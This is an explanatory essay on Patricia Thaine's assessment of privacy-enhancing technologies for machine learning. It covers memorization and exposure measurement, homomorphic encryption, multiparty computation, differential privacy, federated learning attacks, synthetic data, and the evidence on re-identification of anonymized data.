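# Patricia Thaine's assessment of privacy-enhancing technologies for machine learning

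## Who Patricia Thaine is and what private machine learning would require

Patricia Thaine is a computer scientist and entrepreneur in Toronto who works on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while limiting what it reveals about anyone in it. She focuses on machine learning that processes human language. In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples. For language, these are often emails, medical notes or recorded calls, and a model trained on them can reveal parts of them. Since 2018, Thaine has compared ways to protect this data in papers, blog posts and interviews. They range from encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data to simply removing names, and she thinks no single method is enough.

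Thaine told the podcast Datacast in 2020 that she started in liberal arts and English literature, switched to linguistics and programming at McGill University, and then did graduate work at the University of Toronto, where the prospect of deciphering lost languages attracted her. In her doctoral research there, much of it with the computational linguist Gerald Penn, she turned to processing text and speech without exposing them. One of the 2019 papers she lists gives a method for working out how probable short letter sequences are in encrypted text. She also co-organised four PrivateNLP workshops on privacy in language processing between 2020 and 2022.

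In 2019 she founded Private AI with the engineer Pieter Luitjens, and she later went on leave from the doctorate. She told Datacast that she started the company because developers with no training in private machine learning had no tools to work with. Microsoft backed the company, and the Canadian development bank BDC led an investment round in November 2022, according to MaRS's speaker profile, *Patricia Thaine*. Graciano (2025) announced a new chief executive in August 2025 in *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO*. HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026), the notes to an April podcast episode, introduces Thaine as co-founder and chair of Limina, as Private AI is now called. The company changed its name because people kept asking it for language models that run on a customer's own machines, which it does not make. It was still using the new name on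 19 November (Limina, 2026).

Limina sells software that finds and removes personal data in text. Its revenue depends on customers believing they should clean their data before a model processes it, and its marketing promotes that view. The 2026 press release *What Japan's Enterprises Know About AI* calls the cleaning of training data "a precondition for AI development". Thaine's writing and the company's pages are therefore good evidence of what she thinks, but not of how well the product works.

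### Identifiers, and what removing them leaves behind

Suppose a customer writes to a maker of medical devices: "This is Dana Whitlock, 555-0142. I'm 58, I run the bakery in Port Ansel, and my new insulin pump leaks." The name and phone number are direct identifiers, since each picks out one person by itself. The age, town and trade are quasi-identifiers. Many people share each of them, but probably only one 58-year-old runs the bakery in Port Ansel. Diagnoses are quasi-identifiers too, as Thaine's interview with HLTH makes clear, so the insulin pump also helps identify Whitlock, and it is the fact she might least like a stranger to learn.

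Redaction deletes identifiers or replaces them with labels. If the firm redacts only the direct identifiers, the message becomes "This is [NAME], [PHONE]. I'm 58, I run the bakery in Port Ansel, and my new insulin pump leaks." Any neighbour could still work out who wrote it, which is called re-identification.

Pseudonymisation replaces the identifiers with substitutes, so "Dana Whitlock" becomes "Customer 3108". In EU law, the term implies that someone keeps separate information that can restore the name, such as a table linking 3108 to Whitlock. Thaine also uses the term when nobody keeps a link, such as when software replaces the name with another chosen at random. With the table, the firm can still send Whitlock a new pump, but a thief who steals the table can undo the protection.

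De-identification is the general term for removing or changing identifiers to make a person less likely to be recognised. Anonymization is de-identification that continues until someone judges the remaining chance of recognition to be very small. In this example, it might leave "A customer in Ontario reports that a new insulin pump leaks", which is enough to count faulty pumps but not to replace the customer's. There is no single threshold for "very small". The HLTH notes give a target of less than 0.04%, or one in 2,500, for the risk of re-identification. Any such figure depends on assumptions about who is trying to identify the person and what they already know.

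### The four pillars

These terms describe what can happen to a text. Once a firm feeds the text to a model there are more places where it can get out, and Thaine and Penn (2020), in *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI*, a poster for one of the PrivateNLP workshops, divided the problem into four "pillars". Private AI's *The Four Pillars of Privacy-Preserving AI*, a blog post, defines each of them as a guarantee:

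| Guarantee | What it promises | Whom it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data privacy | Nobody can reconstruct the examples that trained the model | The people in those examples | Anyone who can query or obtain the model |
| Input privacy | Nobody else can see what a user submits | The user | Everyone else, including the model's maker |
| Output privacy | Nobody else can see the result | The user | Everyone else, including the model's maker |
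| Model privacy | Nobody can steal the model | The company that built it | Competitors and thieves |

Thaine and Penn were concerned about criminal hackers, incompetent employees, autocratic governments and manipulative companies. Some of these are insiders, so input privacy has to protect data even from the model's own maker, which is a much stricter requirement than ordinary data security. Companies normally encrypt data while sending and storing them but decrypt them for processing, when an employee or an intruder can read them. Even a well-run commercial chatbot that works this way does not provide input privacy under this definition.

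The guarantees are also independent. Suppose the device maker trains a support chatbot on its old messages, including Whitlock's. It could run the chatbot under homomorphic encryption, which lets its servers compute on messages they cannot read. A new customer's question and the answer would then stay private, so input and output privacy would hold. But if the model has memorized Whitlock's phone number, a stranger who asks the right question receives it in an answer that only the stranger can decrypt, and training-data privacy fails.

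The firm could instead train the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result, and then run it in the usual way. This would protect Whitlock's old message well, but every new message would be readable on the servers. Moving the whole model onto customers' phones would solve that problem, because new messages would never leave the phone, but any competitor with a phone could then obtain the model.

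Withholding the text may not be enough for input privacy either. Some systems convert a message into a list of numbers on the user's device and send only the numbers, but an eavesdropper may still infer things about the writer from them. Private AI describes a privacy score, taken from research on text representations, of 1 − X, where X is the attacker's average accuracy at guessing the writer's gender and age. If the attacker is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.2. The score has to be compared with the result of random guessing. In a group that is half men and half women, random guesses at gender are right half the time, so a score of 0.5 on gender alone can mean that the numbers leak nothing.

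Private AI concludes that no single technology covers all four guarantees and that developers have to combine several, for example homomorphic encryption with differential privacy. It concedes that neither researchers nor industry had yet built a system that satisfies all four. It also lists de-identification among the alternatives that lack "robust mathematical guarantees". The company sells de-identification, so this admission is against its interest and deserves some weight.

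Thaine and Penn called privacy and usefulness "positive-sum", because privacy protection gives developers access to data, such as genomes, that its holders would otherwise withhold. This argument is persuasive about access, but the tradeoff is less favorable once a developer has the data. Private AI acknowledges in its own post that differential privacy usually reduces accuracy to some degree.

### Memorization and the planted secret

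Training-data privacy is the least intuitive of the four. A model does not store its training text as a file, so why should anyone be able to get the text back? Thaine's evidence is an experiment from the period when language models were small. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, first circulated in 2018, tested for memorization, meaning a model's retention of specific training examples. (Private AI's post credits the work to "Carlini and Wagner"; the five authors were Nicholas Carlini, Chang Liu, Úlfar Erlingsson, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song.)

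The researchers inserted one invented secret at a random place in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. In the version that Robohub's *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* describes, the secret was the sentence "the random number is 281265017", whose number has nine digits, like an American social security number. They called it a canary, after the bird that warned miners of gas. They then trained a small model on the whole text to predict each character from the ones before it.

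The obvious test is to give the model the start of the sentence and see whether it supplies the number. That can miss a great deal. In a variant from the slides of Carlini and colleagues, the canary gave a social security number for "Nicholas", and the trained model completed the opening words with "disappointed in an". Yet a model can fail to produce a secret and still rate it as far more likely than it should. Looking at the raw likelihood of the sentence does not settle the matter, because ordinary English scores well whether or not the model has seen it: "Mary had a little lamb" will beat a string of unrelated words that really was in the training text. The fair comparison is with sentences that differ only in the digits. The researchers rank the possible numbers by the likelihood that the model gives them and find the place of the true one. From this they compute its exposure:

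exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zero, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks in the middle, at 500 million, the exposure is 1 bit. A rank of 1,000 gives about 19.9 bits, so an attacker who tried numbers in the model's order would need a thousand guesses, compared with an average of half a billion for blind guessing. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed. A model that was not trained on the secret would rank it at random, which gives 1 bit or less half the time and more than 10 bits only about once in a thousand.

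The maximum exposure depends on the size of the list. The exposure of a four-digit code can never exceed 13.3 bits, however thoroughly a model has memorized it, so exposures are comparable only between secrets of the same format.

The result on Thaine and Penn's poster came from a model trained on 5% of the Penn Treebank. Its test loss, the error on text held back from training, was lowest after 10 epochs, or full passes through the training text. The estimated exposure of the secret peaked at the same point. The secret was therefore most exposed when a careful developer would stop training, before performance on new text starts to get worse, so stopping in time would not have prevented memorization. According to Private AI, the researchers reduced exposure by training with differential privacy.

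The experiment established that a model can memorize a sentence that appears in one place in its training text, even when the sentence is of no use for its task. It gives little evidence of how often this happens to real people's data. The models were tiny (a companion plot on the poster used models with about 620,000 adjustable numbers), the secret was artificial, and an attacker would have to know the wording around the secret to exploit the ranking. *The Secret Sharer* also reports a test of the method on Smart Compose, a Google text-prediction model trained on billions of sequences.

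Thaine still relies on the general point. The HLTH notes from 2026 warn that a model trained on real patient records can repeat patients' information once it is in use. Researchers also still use the measure, now to study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants secret codes in such examples and checks both whether the model produces a code and where the code ranks among the alternatives. The ranking can reveal slight memorization that the model's answers do not show. The paper mainly finds that memorization depends on the masked context, the part of each example that the model reads but that training does not score. In a support chatbot, the masked context would typically be the customer's message, and the scored part would be the company's reply. To find out whether Whitlock's number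 is at risk, a developer therefore has to check how the training treats her message as well as whether the message contains the number.

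## Where Thaine says each technology works and falls short

In the PrivacyLabs podcast interview *Privacy Preserving Technologies with Patricia Thaine*, Thaine said that privacy technologies do different jobs, though people often treat them as competitors. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation hide data while computers work on it. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals. Federated learning leaves the data where it is, and synthetic data replaces the original data.

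### Homomorphic encryption

Suppose a customer encrypts two numbers, a and b, and sends the ciphertexts to a server. A homomorphic scheme lets the server combine them into a ciphertext that decrypts to a + b, or into one that decrypts to a × b. The server never holds the key, so it cannot read the inputs or the answer. With addition and multiplication, it can compute any polynomial, such as 3x² + 2x + 1.

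Between layers, a neural network also passes each number through an activation function. Two common ones are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Neither is a polynomial. Homomorphic encryption handles polynomials, and developers have to approximate everything else, as Thaine correctly explained in the abstract of a 2019 talk (University of Toronto, *Lecture*) and in her decision chart (Private AI, *Privacy Enhancing Technologies Decision Tree*). Private AI's post on the four pillars wrongly states that homomorphic encryption "allows for non-polynomial operations".

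One approximation is to change the network's activation function. CryptoNets, an earlier system, used x² instead of ReLU and still correctly classified 99% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. *Efficient Evaluation of Activation Functions over Encrypted Data* (Thaine, Gorbunov and Penn, 2019) keeps the original function f and has the server look up its value in a table. This is difficult because the server must pick the right entry without learning which one it picked.

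In their example, the possible inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and the encrypted input is 4. The server subtracts 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 from the input, which gives encryptions of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. It then rotates this list and multiplies it by the rotated copy, three times over, until each position holds the product of eight of the nine differences. The product is 0 at every position except the one for f(4), where it leaves out the zero difference and equals 576. The scheme's arithmetic wraps around at 65,537, so multiplying by a constant prepared in advance, 14,450, turns 576 into 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The server multiplies this encrypted list by the table and adds up the results to get an encrypted f(4).

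The table has to be short, and rounding its inputs makes that possible. Thaine and her co-authors tried the method on a network that learns to compress and redraw MNIST digits. Over ten passes through the data, they counted about 549 million distinct inputs to the network's sigmoid. Rounding reduced these to 52 or 6, depending on the precision, so a table of 65 entries was enough. But lookups were slow, and a network makes many of them for one prediction. On a laptop, lookup time grew in proportion to table size, and their plot for tables of 5 to 129 entries has a scale that runs to 250 seconds.

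Thaine had already run into this limit in 2017, when she tried to start a company that combined homomorphic encryption with language processing. She "scrapped it because it wasn't going to scale", she said in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning and NLP* on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast. She recommends homomorphic encryption for short, repeatable computations on data sensitive enough to justify a delay, such as checking whether a social security number appears in a database.

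Encrypted language models have since become possible, but they remain very slow. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) had a server generate text from an encrypted prompt without help from the user's computer. They used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on an Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres. Reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and generating each token (a word or part of one) took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before they optimized the system. At that rate, a reply of 50 tokens takes almost nine hours.

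Larger models can run too. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that takes about 366 seconds to pass a 128-token input once through every layer of Llama 3 8B, without generating a written reply. This is 4.51 times faster than an earlier system on the same hardware. *TurboFHE*, a November 2026 paper on spreading the work over several processors, still describes encrypted inference as "computationally intensive and memory demanding". Thaine's 2017 judgement therefore still holds for chatbots, though it never applied to small lookups.

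### Secure multiparty computation

Thaine's standard example of multiparty computation is a group of hospitals that want to analyse their patients' genomes together without showing one another the data. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 20 patients with a rare variant and want only the total. The first splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 105, −61 and −32. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which split and share their own counts in the same way. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 39, and no hospital has seen another's count.

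Thaine described a more general technique, garbled circuits, to PrivacyLabs. One party scrambles every step of a computation, and the other runs the scrambled version and can read only the final output. The parties can compute any function this way, including ReLU, but they have to exchange a lot of data. Thaine and colleagues listed this as a limitation in their 2019 slides, and added that a data owner may have a weak computer or be offline. In her chart, Thaine therefore reserves the method for parties who each contribute sensitive data, run repeatable algorithms and can handle the traffic.

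Activation functions take the most resources here as well. According to *Tabula*, a paper that proposes replacing garbled circuits with encrypted lookup tables, garbled circuits transfer kilobytes of data for each activation. A network with a million activations would need to transfer gigabytes for a single prediction. In *SEAF*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) still count these functions among the most resource-intensive operations in two-party computation.

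### Differential privacy

Encryption does nothing about what a correct answer reveals. If only two hospitals had computed their total, each could have subtracted its own count and learned the other's. Differential privacy deals with this by making the answer random. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

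Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, a person's presence in the data hardly changes the probability of any result. Their presence can multiply that probability by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. The δ is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails.

Thaine's example is a database query for the number of people who have green hair and smoke. If the true answer is one, an exact reply exposes that person. The usual method for counts adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, so at ε = 0.5 the reply is off by about two. An error of that size hides the one smoker with green hair but is negligible in a study of thousands of smokers.

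Training computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters that would improve its performance on that example. Private training first clips each gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then adds up the clipped gradients in a batch, adds noise in proportion to that length, and updates the model with the result. Clipping limits the influence of any one example, so a known amount of noise can hide that influence.

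Thaine also recommends PATE, a method from the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on how to label new examples. One person's record affects only one vote, so it can hardly matter when 240 of 250 models agree. Private AI's description of PATE omits the essential step of adding noise to the vote counts. Without noise, one record could decide a close vote, and the result could reveal that record. Each vote also weakens the privacy guarantee, so developers normally have the models label a limited set of public examples and train a final model on those.

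Private AI's post credits both methods with improving how well models generalize. The largest test so far points the other way. Google trained a language model with a billion parameters entirely under differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and published the scores in a technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025):

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
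|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and much of its design. Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private training also requires very large batches, of about 518,000 text sequences each, to keep the noise small relative to the learning signal.

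The loss is also large for a firm that only fine-tunes an existing model on its own data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that with private fine-tuning at ε = 8, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 90% to 77%. Its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 80% to 48%, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered each score by only about two more points. Most of the loss therefore came from training privately at all, and a looser setting would not have recovered much of it.

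The guarantee also applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the post that announced the model, explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally repeat one that occurs in many. For a fact that appears in k sequences, ε becomes kε. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and seven copies give ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million.

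Google found no memorization when it tested about a million samples of the training text. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used harder material, about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for the larger, non-private Gemma 2 2B. This does not break the guarantee, which does not cover repeated text. But a support customer like Dana Whitlock may write many times and give her phone number each time. The device maker would have to apply the guarantee to each customer rather than each message, which takes more noise.

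### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to users' devices. Each device computes a gradient from its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the gradients to improve the model. Google trains its phone keyboard, Gboard, this way. According to Private AI's post, the method "is only truly made private" when developers combine it with differentially private training and use multiparty computation to add up the updates.

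Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, showed that federated learning alone gives little protection. A neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the user's data and w and b are the neuron's parameters. If the neuron is active, its gradient for b is some number g, and its gradient for w is g times x. The device sends both gradients, so the server can divide the second by the first to recover x exactly. When a device averages gradients over many examples, this division normally produces a mixture of the examples. But if a neuron outputs zero for every example except one, only that example contributes to the neuron's gradient, and the server can recover it in the same way.

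In Private AI's *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2022), Thaine interviewed Franziska Boenisch about the work. Boenisch said that a server that follows the rules and only looks at what it receives can extract about 20 of the 100 images in a batch. A malicious server can extract more by altering the model before sending it out, so that neurons output zero more often. The paper reports perfect recovery of more than 50% of the images in batches of up to 100, and more than 65% of the texts in batches of 100 film reviews. The attack needs a suitable layer in the model, which the server can include because it chooses the model.

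Boenisch explained that a malicious server can also defeat the obvious defence, secure aggregation. This is the multiparty computation that Thaine recommends, in which the server sees only the sum of many users' updates. The server may control some of the participating devices and have them all send zeros, or it may send everyone except its target a model that produces zero gradients. The sum is then the target's update. Differential privacy does not automatically fix this. If the server is supposed to add the noise, it can leave it out. If each device adds enough noise to protect itself, the model becomes much less accurate. If each device adds only a share of the noise needed, the devices depend on secure aggregation again.

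Boenisch advised users not to take part unless they trust the server. The minimum she set for a trustworthy operator was noise added on the devices, secure aggregation, large batches, a public record of each version of the model, and updates inside protected hardware. Thaine's combination therefore works against a curious server but not necessarily a malicious one. This matters because Thaine and Penn wanted protection from insiders, and Boenisch thought two or three rogue employees could be enough to alter a model.

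### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, a developer trains a model on real records and has it generate artificial ones with similar patterns. The model can memorize real people's data and reproduce it, so synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous, even though it is meant to describe patients or customers who do not exist.

Thaine told PrivacyLabs that she supports measuring this risk. She pointed to Khaled El Emam's company Replica Analytics, which had applied measures of re-identification risk from older anonymization methods to synthetic data. In her view, developers can use these measures to learn whether the output preserves privacy. She said there was very little research on that question.

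Many companies measure the privacy of synthetic data only by how closely its records resemble real ones, but researchers have reconstructed details of individual people from datasets that passed such tests. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, consider two other risks critical: that an attacker can tell whether a person was in the original data, and that an attacker can infer something sensitive about that person. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) adds attacks on the generator itself to the assessment.

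Measuring a synthetic dataset can reveal problems without guaranteeing that the dataset is good. *Synthetic Data*, the first quantitative evaluation of the privacy gained from such datasets, covered a wide range of generators and found that their output either failed to stop such inferences or lost its usefulness. A developer can train the generator with differential privacy to get a formal guarantee, but this causes the loss of accuracy described above.

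### Combining the technologies

Private AI's post proposes six combinations. Four of them pair either homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation with either differential privacy or PATE. The other two are federated learning with both differential privacy and multiparty computation, and federated learning with both PATE and homomorphic encryption. In every case, one part hides data during the computation and another limits what the trained model can reveal. Each combination also has the drawbacks of its parts, so homomorphic encryption with differential privacy would give the device maker a less accurate chatbot that takes hours to reply.

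Thaine's decision chart, whose second version Private AI (2020) published for developers and managers, leads to cheaper methods. Suppose the device maker wants to train a chatbot on its old support chats. The chart starts with consent, and a firm without it should "go get consent or forget about it". If Whitlock and the other customers have agreed, the choice of method depends on what the firm is building and where the data is. The firm wants to train a model on general patterns in how customers describe faults, not to make predictions about Whitlock, and it already holds the chats in a central database. The chart therefore leads to differentially private training, or training on pseudonymised or synthetic data. If the chats had stayed on customers' phones, it would lead to federated learning with both of its protections.

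The firm may also want to answer new customers without being able to read their messages. Thaine suggests homomorphic encryption for this if users can wait for a reply. If they cannot, as with a live chatbot, she suggests a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system cannot read.

The weak point of this path is its training advice, which offers three options joined by "or", with no question in the chart to help the firm choose among them. Differentially private training limits what the model can reveal about any example, with a known loss of accuracy. Pseudonymised chats protect Whitlock only if the software finds her details, and synthetic chats protect her only if the generator has not copied those details.

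*Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*, a more recent guide by Google engineers Amin, Critides and colleagues, also recommends layering several technologies and keeping fully homomorphic encryption for specific cases. But it includes an option missing from Thaine's chart. To personalize a model, it recommends providing a user's data only at the moment of use, or making a separate model for each user, rather than training one model on everyone's data, which may leak one person's details to another. The device maker could fetch Whitlock's order history when she writes in and never train on it. Other customers then couldn't extract it from the model, but the chatbot also wouldn't learn how pumps fail from her old chats.

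## Whether anonymized data can stay anonymous

In her decision chart, Thaine offers pseudonymised text as an alternative to differentially private training. That advice is sound only if removing identifiers protects people, and Thaine once doubted that it does. In Private AI's *Data Anonymization* (2021), a blog post subtitled "Perspectives from a Former Skeptic", she recalls her "tremendous mistrust of anonymization" when she first worked on privacy technologies. Headlines about datasets whose anonymization had been broken added to her mistrust, as did a remark by Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped invent differential privacy, that "anonymized data isn't".

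Dwork objects that anyone who anonymizes a dataset has to guess what an attacker already knows in order to decide which details could identify a person. A hospital can find out which voter lists are on sale, but not what a patient's neighbours remember or what another company will publish next year. The US standards agency NIST (2016) similarly noted that data that look properly de-identified today may become identifiable after a future release, and by then nobody can take the data back. Differential privacy doesn't require this guess, because it limits the influence of one person's data whatever the attacker knows.

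Thaine replies that the famous datasets whose anonymization was broken "were never truly anonymous in the first place". When she looked into the attacks, she found that publishers had removed names but left in ages, sexes and approximate locations, without checking how many people shared each combination. If she is right, the attacks show that careless anonymization fails but are little evidence about whether careful anonymization works.

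### The Weld case and k-anonymity

The best-known attack fits Thaine's description well. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which insures state employees in Massachusetts, gave researchers hospital records for about 135,000 people. It had removed names and addresses but left each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the records of the governor, William Weld. She paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where he lived. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) examines the usual account of the match in detail. In that account, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of the men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent Weld's medical records to his office.

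Six candidates shared Weld's birth date, so an attacker who knew only that would have had a one-in-six chance of guessing right. Adding his sex raised the chance to one in three, and adding his ZIP code seemed to make it a certainty.

k-anonymity turns this counting into a rule for publishers. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it occurs in at least k records. An attacker who knows only those details can then do no better than pick one of k records, so the risk of a correct match is at most 1/k. Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, gives an example with four people:

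| ZIP code and age before | ZIP code and age after |
|---|---|
| 4217, 34 | 4217, 30–39 |
| 4217, 39 | 4217, 30–39 |
| 1742, 75 | 1000–1999, 75–79 |
| 1691, 77 | 1000–1999, 75–79 |

Before the change, every record is unique, so k is 1. Afterwards, each record matches another, so k is 2 and the risk of re-identification is at most one half. If the dataset also included a 13-year-old in ZIP code 9755, the ranges would have to be so wide that the publisher would do better to delete that record.

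HIPAA, the US health privacy law, now requires similar blurring. Under its Safe Harbor rule, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, keeps only the year of a birth date and usually keeps only the first three digits of a ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that about 7,300 men would have matched Weld on the details that remained. This is strong evidence for Thaine's argument, since a simple precaution would have prevented anyone from using the voter list to identify him.

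K-anonymity protects only against re-identification through the attributes that the publisher has listed as quasi-identifiers. Desfontaines notes that there is no universal test for which attributes belong on the list, and no agreed value of k. The rule also fails when all k records in a group contain the same diagnosis, because an attacker can then learn a person's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. Thaine's post mentions l-diversity, a later rule that requires varied sensitive values within each group.

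Barth-Jones also disputes that the voter list identified Weld. The list covered only 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared his birthday and ZIP code. Barth-Jones puts the chance that Weld was the only match at 62%, based on the 174 men aged 50 whom the 2000 census counted there. This is too low, because the list already showed that no other registered man matched. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of adults were missing from the list, which leaves about 60 unlisted men. The chance that none of them had Weld's birthday is (364/365)⁶⁰, or about 85%.

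An attacker didn't need the list anyway. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones concludes that the case was unusual, which is fair because few patients make the news. But the case also supports Dwork, because a publisher who carefully counted birthdays and ZIP codes would still have overlooked the newspapers. Safe Harbor now removes admission dates too, but it leaves diagnoses and procedures in place.

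Thaine's post gets this history wrong. It credits Sweeney with a 2016 study that found a 42.8% risk of matching anaesthesia records to Texas hospital data, and says she used this information to find Weld. She had found Weld 19 years before that study. O'Neill, Dexter and Zhang calculated the figure in *The Risks to Patient Privacy from Publishing Data from Clinical Anesthesia Studies* (2016). It is the chance that an attacker could match a randomly chosen surgical patient to a unique record in the Texas database. The study's press release, Newswise's *Posting Anonymized Research Data May Pose Threats to Patient Privacy* (2016), also mentions a public figure whom researchers had found through voter data, which may explain why the post combines the two stories.

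The mistake matters because the Texas study is harder for Thaine to answer than the Weld case. The most revealing details were the hospital and the combination of surgical procedures, and according to the press release, complying with Safe Harbor does not stop every attack.

### What the success rates measure

Thaine's main evidence is a review of attacks that researchers, journalists and others had carried out. For *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched three databases for work indexed before the end of October 2010 and screened about 1,500 articles. They kept only studies that had re-identified real people, which left 14 attacks, six of them on health data. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of records, and 34% in the attacks on health data. The 95% confidence interval for health data is very wide, from 0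 to 74%.

Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met an existing standard for de-identification. One matched British census records to a household survey, and the researchers confirmed eight matches. In the other, which Thaine cites, a team working for the US health department compared 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients with a commercial marketing database. The hospital system confirmed two matches, or 0.013% of the records. Thaine writes that only one attack had ever succeeded against truly anonymized data, which is right for the health data in the review but not for the review as a whole.

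The review supports her claim that most of the broken datasets had been badly prepared. It doesn't establish that good preparation works, and El Emam and colleagues call the evidence "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". One attack is a small sample, and that attack couldn't identify anyone missing from the marketing database. Criminals also don't publish their successful attacks. The review repeats an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry. El Emam also had a commercial interest, which the team disclosed in a later *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015). He had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the same field.

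Thaine compares the 0.013% with "HIPAA Safe Harbor's acceptable risk threshold" of 0.04%, which the HLTH podcast notes also give as a target. HIPAA contains no such threshold. Barth-Jones traces the number to Sweeney's 2007 testimony, in which she estimated that 0.04% of Americans could be identified in Safe Harbor data from their year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. The figure is thus an estimate of the risk that remains when the rule is followed. Under HIPAA's alternative to Safe Harbor, an expert must judge that the risk is "very small", according to the standard as quoted by NCVHS (2017), a committee that advises the US health department.

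A far more alarming number comes from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*: 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans correctly. They didn't attack anyone to get it. They fitted a statistical model to a 5% census sample from Massachusetts and estimated how many residents would be unique. If a combination of attributes has probability p, the chance that nobody else in a population of n people shares it is

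(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Every extra attribute makes p smaller, so this chance soon approaches 1. For Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, the model gives a 58% chance that he was unique. Even if he was not, a match could be right by luck, so the chance of a correct match is 77%. Adding that he had five children raises it to 99.8%.

The model also weakens Barth-Jones's argument that attackers need a complete list of the population before they can trust a match. When Rocher and colleagues trained it on 1% samples of US census data, it was wrong about only 5.3% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique.

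| Figure | What it measures | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Average success of published attacks on health data, most of it poorly de-identified | Varies by attack |
| 0.013% | Confirmed matches in one attack on Safe Harbor records | A marketing database |
| 0.04% | Estimated share of Americans identifiable in Safe Harbor data | A full population list |
| 42.8% | Chance of matching a surgical patient to a unique record in Texas | The patient's anaesthesia record |
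| 99.98% | Modelled share of Massachusetts residents who are unique | 15 exact attributes of the target |

The 0.013% and 99.98% figures are compatible because Safe Harbor blurs or removes some of the details that make people unique, and the attacker with the marketing database knew far fewer than 15 facts about each patient. But Safe Harbor leaves many other attributes intact, such as number of children, and a company that sells detailed consumer profiles as "anonymous" is much closer to the situation Rocher and colleagues describe.

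### Setting a threshold in advance

Thaine's reply to Dwork would be true by definition if every dataset that someone breaks is judged never to have been truly anonymous, because no attack could then count against anonymization. It would also be useless to a hospital that has to decide now whether to publish its data.

Researchers can make a claim of anonymity falsifiable by stating an acceptable risk before publication and then testing the data against it. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* did this with insurance claims from 113,000 patients, prepared for a public prediction contest. The team set the limit at 0.05 for each patient, equivalent to k = 20. Since 0.8% of patients remained above the limit, the team predicted that an attacker would identify at most 5.8% of patients. A simulated attack, which could have disproved that prediction, identified 0.84%. The expected rate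 for an attack using California's voter list was 0.0005%.

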